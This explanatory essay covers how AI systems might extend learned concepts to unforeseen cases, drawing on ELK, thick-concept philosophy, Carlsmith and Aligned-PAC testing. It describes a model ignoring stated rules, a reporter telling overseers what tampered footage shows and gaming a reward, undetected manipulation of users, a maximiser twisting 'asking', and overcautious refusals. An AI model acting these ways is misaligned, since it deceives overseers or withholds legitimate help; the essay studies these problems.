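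Even a learner that understands a reason may not act on it. Google DeepMind's early models could list the traits from the documents before they reliably showed those traits in conversation. In the world of trading ships, Baines and colleagues read what a model wrote as it decided which crew to send. The model often used the charter to narrow its options, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in the documents, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

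## How should a concept be applied to cases nobody foresaw?

People who label examples or write down reasons can only take into account cases they have thought of. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece. A machine could learn to sort such pictures perfectly, but he says it still could not judge whether switching off Terri Schiavo's life support was murder.

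Schiavo, who lived in Florida, collapsed in 1990 and never regained awareness. She could breathe, but a feeding tube kept her alive. Her husband said she would not have wanted to live like this, and her parents fought for years to keep the tube in. The courts sided with her husband, and she died in March 2005, about two weeks after doctors removed the tube for the last time.

In ancient Greece, a person in this state would soon have died. Nobody labelling the pictures would have had to decide whether breathing matters more than awareness, or whether withdrawing treatment is a kind of killing. These considerations had no effect on the labels, or in Yudkowsky's phrase "cast no shadow on the training data", so more pictures of the same kind would not help.

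People know at once how they want molecular smiley faces to be classified, but the labels fail to convey it. Schiavo's own family could not agree on the answer in her case. Yudkowsky expects many future cases like hers, which people could settle only by moral argument. These are examples of open texture in which someone's life may depend on the decision.

His argument is about labels, but a machine may have other things to learn from. For example, Plato criticised doctors who prolonged the lives of incurably ill patients. He didn't know about feeding tubes, but a machine that had read him would at least have had something to reason from when asked about them.

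### Leaving values out

Perhaps a machine could avoid such questions by telling us the facts and leaving the decision to us. This hope lies behind *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a proposal from the non-profit Alignment Research Center. It describes a model that predicts what cameras will show. People use the model to find actions that lead to good-looking footage, but some of those actions might work by tampering with the cameras. The model may have information about the tampering that the footage does not show, and the proposal aims to train a "reporter" that answers questions using this information.

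In the centre's standard example, a thief takes a diamond from its pedestal and makes the camera show it still there. *ELK prize results* compares two reporters that the same training might produce. The "direct translator" reports what the model has worked out, so it answers that the diamond is gone. The "human simulator" gives the answer a person would give after watching the footage, which is that the diamond is still there. The two agree whenever the footage is accurate, so examples that people can label correctly by watching it do not determine which reporter the training produces.

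One suggested remedy was to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict, since the human simulator's answers ought to vary less. The centre found that a bad reporter could also earn this reward by using the model's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any situation that fits the footage, and then describing it.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, raised a different problem in *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*. His argument has four steps:

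1. The training questions are meant to be value-neutral, such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" rather than "Should we go ahead with this plan?"
2. A machine's plans may lead to situations so strange that our present concepts break down.
3. People respond to such situations by revising their concepts, and how they revise them depends on what they value.
4. The training questions leave values out, so a machine that has learned our present concepts perfectly from them still cannot predict how we would extend them.

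Suppose a plan involves taking the diamond apart atom by atom and building an identical one in its place. A dealer who wants to sell the diamond would probably say it is still on the pedestal. Someone who inherited it from her grandmother might say it is not, because she wanted the stone her grandmother wore. The two would have given the same answers to every earlier question about the diamond.

The proposal deals only with questions that have unambiguous answers, so Miles's argument does not refute it. But the plans of a powerful machine are likely to raise questions without such answers. Miles argues for his third step but does not prove it. The step needs support because people might revise some concepts for reasons that have little to do with their values.

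### Whales and aircraft

Kaj Sotala (2015) gives an example that supports Miles. Before aircraft, owning land could include owning everything above it, since nobody else had any use for the sky. Once there were aircraft, people had to decide whether a pilot needs permission from every landowner below. Sotala guesses that they reasoned from things they already cared about: a plane high overhead does the owner no harm, and flying would be impossible if pilots needed everyone's consent. Some landowners presumably cared more about control of their property and would have decided differently.

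The US Supreme Court weighed competing interests in 1946 when it rejected the old doctrine that land ownership extends to the heavens but sided with a farmer whose chickens had died when low-flying military planes frightened them. A machine with perfect knowledge of property law in 1850 could not have found this compromise in that law, because the compromise also depended on how much people valued air travel, quiet and their livestock.

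Sotala also describes a revision of a concept in which values play little part. Children rarely mind giving up the height of the glass as a measure of how much juice it holds, because they wanted more juice all along and the concept of volume helps them get it.

In a similar case from science, Carl Linnaeus moved whales from the fishes to the mammals in 1758 because they have lungs and warm blood and suckle their young. The new grouping explained more about whales than the old one did. A machine that was good at finding explanations could have made the same change without knowing anything about what people value. If Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is right, many revisions may be like this.

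But explanation did not settle every use of the word "fish". In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether whale oil was fish oil under a law that made merchants pay to have fish oil inspected. A leading naturalist testified that whales are not fish, but the jury sided with the inspector. The case depended on the law's purpose. Miles could say that biologists had a purpose too, to explain things, but a machine could hardly learn about the world without sharing that purpose. His argument is therefore strongest for concepts like ownership, murder and harm, which people use mainly to decide what to do.

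Even when science changes a concept, values can determine how much of everyday life changes with it. Sotala imagines training an AI to stay in a box, where "in" has its everyday meaning. If the AI then learns quantum mechanics, in which location is no longer a fundamental concept, it might conclude that the instruction no longer means anything. Physicists who learn the same theory still don't step out of sixth-floor windows, because they use the everyday description to avoid getting hurt. Sotala would like an AI to keep caring about the box in everyday terms for a similar reason, but he says he has no rigorous way to achieve this.

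### The outsider and "cruel"

McDowell's argument about the outsider is an older form of the idea that extending a concept requires knowing about values. He doubted that words like "chaste" and "cruel" always follow a factual pattern that an outsider could spot. For example, people can be cruel with a whip, a joke, a long silence or a truth told at the wrong moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Margaret Little's observation that we would struggle to say what cruel acts have in common without relying on our understanding of cruelty.

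McDowell did not require the outsider to share the community's values. In the passage that Blomberg (2007) quotes in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, the outsider may reject what the community admires, but he fails because he does not even try to make sense of the admiration. Blomberg complains that neither McDowell nor Williams explains how making sense of a community's values differs from sharing them. For a machine, the difference is fairly clear, since it could use information about our values to predict what we will call cruel without sharing those values.

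The philosopher R. M. Hare denied that even this much was necessary. He imagined a hard-bitten person who does not admire kindness but has noticed which qualities other people call kind. When someone new turns up with very similar qualities, this person can easily predict that others will call her kind. Blomberg replies that Hare simply assumes these qualities form a factual pattern, which is what McDowell doubted.

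Simon Blackburn thought that some of these words follow such a pattern. According to Blomberg, Blackburn held that "cruel" and "courageous" pick out recognisable kinds of behaviour, but "funny" and "gross" do not. One reason to expect patterns is that words without them would be harder to teach.

In the 1990s, Jonathan Dancy argued that connectionist models, the forerunners of today's neural networks, could in principle learn a concept whose cases share no factual feature. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, doubts that the lack of a shared feature has much to do with values. Perhaps nothing unites all pains or all beliefs except that they are pains or beliefs. If a machine can learn "pain" from the way people talk, a lack of common features does not by itself prevent it from learning "cruel".

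These replies make it plausible that an outsider with enough data could predict most uses of "cruel", and language models already handle ordinary cases well. But Hare's example was a person with qualities "very like" those people already called kind, whereas the ancient Greeks had seen nothing very like Schiavo's situation. Past usage cannot reveal a decision that a community has not yet made.

### One correct extension, or ours?

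If people have not decided whether a concept applies to a case, is there a correct answer for a machine to find? The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, compares much of philosophy to generalising out of distribution. Our judgements about familiar cases are like training data. Philosophers look for principles that fit those judgements and test them on strange cases, as Gettier did with the definition of knowledge. When a principle and a judgement conflict, philosophers have to give one up, and people who start from the same judgements can make different choices.

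Carlsmith's example is whether we may use pigs in medical experiments. He thinks there may be no single correct way to extend our moral practices to this question. We may still care a great deal about how a machine extends them, because we want it to use "our" method, even though we cannot describe that method very well. Different species might arrive at the same physics without arriving at the same ethics, so teaching a machine to extend ethical concepts may be more like bringing it up in a culture than like teaching it science.

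People extend concepts to new cases in different ways, so asking a machine to extend them in "our" way leaves open whose way it should follow. Carlsmith compares the question of whose philosophy a machine should follow to the question of whose values it should serve, and he does not try to settle either.

If there is one correct way to extend a concept to new cases, a capable machine might discover it by reasoning, but if there is only the way humans would extend it, the machine has to learn that from us. Carlsmith expects a superintelligence to learn the human way easily, and worries more about whether it would use it. Training it to do so may be unusually hard, because developers can check a model's short-term forecasts against what happened but can't check its ethical judgements in the same way.

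Carlsmith does not think a machine has to extend every concept exactly as we would. A machine with a slightly different concept of honesty could still be honest in all the cases that matter. It is more likely to run into trouble if it tries to be as honest as possible, because maximising anything tends to lead to strange cases. He also points out that it takes no subtle philosophy to see that a machine should not kill everyone or lie about its motives.

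He adds that edge cases often matter less to us. If we value life and come across a self-copying pattern in a computer, the features that make us unsure whether it is alive also make us less concerned about it. But Schiavo's case was also an edge case, and people cared about it so much that Congress passed a law to have federal courts review it.

Carlsmith worries most about manipulation. Advanced AI systems will probably be able to influence the people they talk to in ways those people do not notice or understand. We cannot label examples of influence we don't understand, so we would have to rely on the AI to extend the concept of manipulation to them as we would want. He thinks many other hard questions can wait until safe AI systems can help with them, but the question of what counts as manipulation cannot, because those systems will already be able to manipulate the people they are helping.

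### Asking, refusing and staying close

A learner that cannot work out how to extend a concept may still notice that it has reached a doubtful case. In 2016 Jessica Taylor and colleagues at MIRI described two approaches. In ambiguity detection, the learner looks for cases that fit some of the concepts consistent with its examples but not others. A learner with a conservative concept accepts only cases close to ones it knows are acceptable.

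Suppose a machine prepares baths for a frail patient and has to learn which temperatures are suitable. A nurse has told it that 35, 36 and 38°C are suitable, 28°C is too cold and 45°C is too hot. Assume the right rule is a range of whole degrees. The lowest suitable temperature could be anything from 29 to 35°C and the highest anything from 38 to 44°C, so 7 × 7 = 49 rules fit the examples.

| Temperature | Rules that accept it | Following the majority | Asking when rules disagree | Conservative concept |
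|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36°C | 49 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 33°C | 35 | Accept | Ask | Reject |
| 41°C | 28 | Accept | Ask | Reject |
| 50°C | 0 | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Suppose the nurse would accept any temperature from 33 to 40°C. A machine that follows the majority will run a bath at 41°C, which is too hot. The conservative machine never makes this kind of mistake because it uses only temperatures from 35 to 38°C, but those are only four of the eight suitable temperatures. If it also had to learn how deep the bath should be and how long it should last, and its examples covered half of the suitable range for each, it would allow only one in eight of the suitable baths.

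The machine that asks loses nothing permanently, but it takes up the nurse's time. The rules disagree about 12 temperatures, so it may need up to 12 questions if it asks about each temperature as it comes up, though six are enough if it chooses them well. More generally, if the right rule is on the learner's list and people answer correctly, each question about a case where the remaining rules disagree eliminates at least one of them, so the learner needs fewer questions than there are rules. That limit is reassuring for 49 rules but useless for the enormous number of ways people might extend "harm". Asking can also become a nuisance, as with the version of Gemini that asked for clarification about 1 + 1.

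If nobody is available to answer, the machine can refuse to act in the disputed cases, but refusing is not always safe. A patient who needs a bath may suffer without one, and in Schiavo's case leaving the feeding tube in was itself a decision. The cautious choice also depends on how the concept is used. A machine should apply "suitable bath" narrowly, because it is allowed to act when the label fits, and "harm" broadly, because it is forbidden to act when that label fits. But if it applies "harm" broadly, it may refuse to help with surgery.

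All of these methods depend on which rules the learner considers. All 49 rules are about temperature, so they would all accept a 37°C bath with bleach in it, and the machine would not ask about it. The same limit applies to learning from the Greek pictures. Suppose a learner considers three rules for being alive: breathing, having a heartbeat, and being able to respond to other people. The first two count Schiavo as alive and the third does not, so the learner would at least discover that her case was doubtful. A learner that considered only breathing would be confident that she was alive. Neither learner could work out from the pictures whether removing the tube was murder.

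Carlsmith thinks a machine that is not trying to escape our control could often "just ask us" about doubtful cases. He reports an objection from Yudkowsky, who imagined a machine that makes as many paperclips as possible and asks people whether doubtful objects count. Yudkowsky argued that this machine would also look for doubtful cases of "asking", "people" and "saying yes". Carlsmith replies that these concepts only need to withstand as much pressure as the machine puts on them, which may be modest if it is not maximising anything.

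A machine that sincerely asks still has to describe the case fairly, since its description may determine the answer. It also has to decide whom to ask. Schiavo's husband and her parents, for example, would have given it opposite answers.

### Testing on requirements held back

Developers usually can't wait for a strange case to find out how a model will handle it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose testing a model on requirements that played no part in its training. Their framework, Aligned-PAC learning, builds on ordinary PAC learning, which deals with whether success on some examples carries over to others from the same source. It adds the question of whether success on some requirements carries over to others from the same family.

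A requirement consists of a way of scoring errors, a range of situations, and a maximum acceptable average error. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to drive much as people do on ordinary roads, and another to avoid collisions in dangerous situations. The thresholds matter because once a car is good enough at ordinary driving, further improvement doesn't count toward that requirement. If developers looked only at the average error over all driving, small improvements on wide, empty roads could hide a failure to avoid rare hazards.

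Let *r* be a model's average error on a requirement and *τ* the highest acceptable error, both between 0 and 1. The violation is (*r* − *τ*)² if *r* is above *τ* and zero otherwise. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define the misalignment gap as the average violation over the whole family of requirements, minus the average over the requirements used in training. A large gap means that the model's results on the training requirements greatly understate its average violation over the whole family.

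To estimate the gap to within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, their simplest method needs *N* fresh requirements with *k* examples of each:

*N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε², k = 1/ε (both rounded up)*

To be within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, we set ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05. The method then needs 3,506 fresh requirements with 10 examples each, plus the same number of new examples from the training requirements, for a total of 70,120 examples. A more complicated method needs far fewer examples when ε is very small, but Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that, in the worst case, the number of fresh requirements must grow in proportion to 1/ε² for any method.

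A test with an error of 0.1 can miss substantial violations, because the violations are squared. For example, a model could meet every training requirement but exceed the acceptable error by 0.3 on every other requirement in the family. Its gap would be only 0.3² = 0.09, so the test could report no gap. To measure the gap to within 0.01, the simple method would need about 350,000 fresh requirements.

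Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also describe a less resource-intensive test, which a model passes only if its measured error is acceptable on every requirement sampled. With 60 fresh requirements and 35 examples of each, a model that exceeds the acceptable error by more than 0.1 on over 10 per cent of the family has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. A model that only just meets its requirements can still fail by chance.

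These guarantees apply to a model that developers finished training before the test. If developers use the results to improve the model, they need fresh requirements to test it again. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a model has to train on before it will meet others in the same family.

The guarantees also don't cover requirements outside the family. Three thousand variations on stopping at a stop sign reveal little about how a car will respond to a child running into the road. Someone has to think of that case, or at least of a family of situations that includes it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could look for missing requirements by examining where models fail, but they warn that it may have the same blind spots as the model it is testing.
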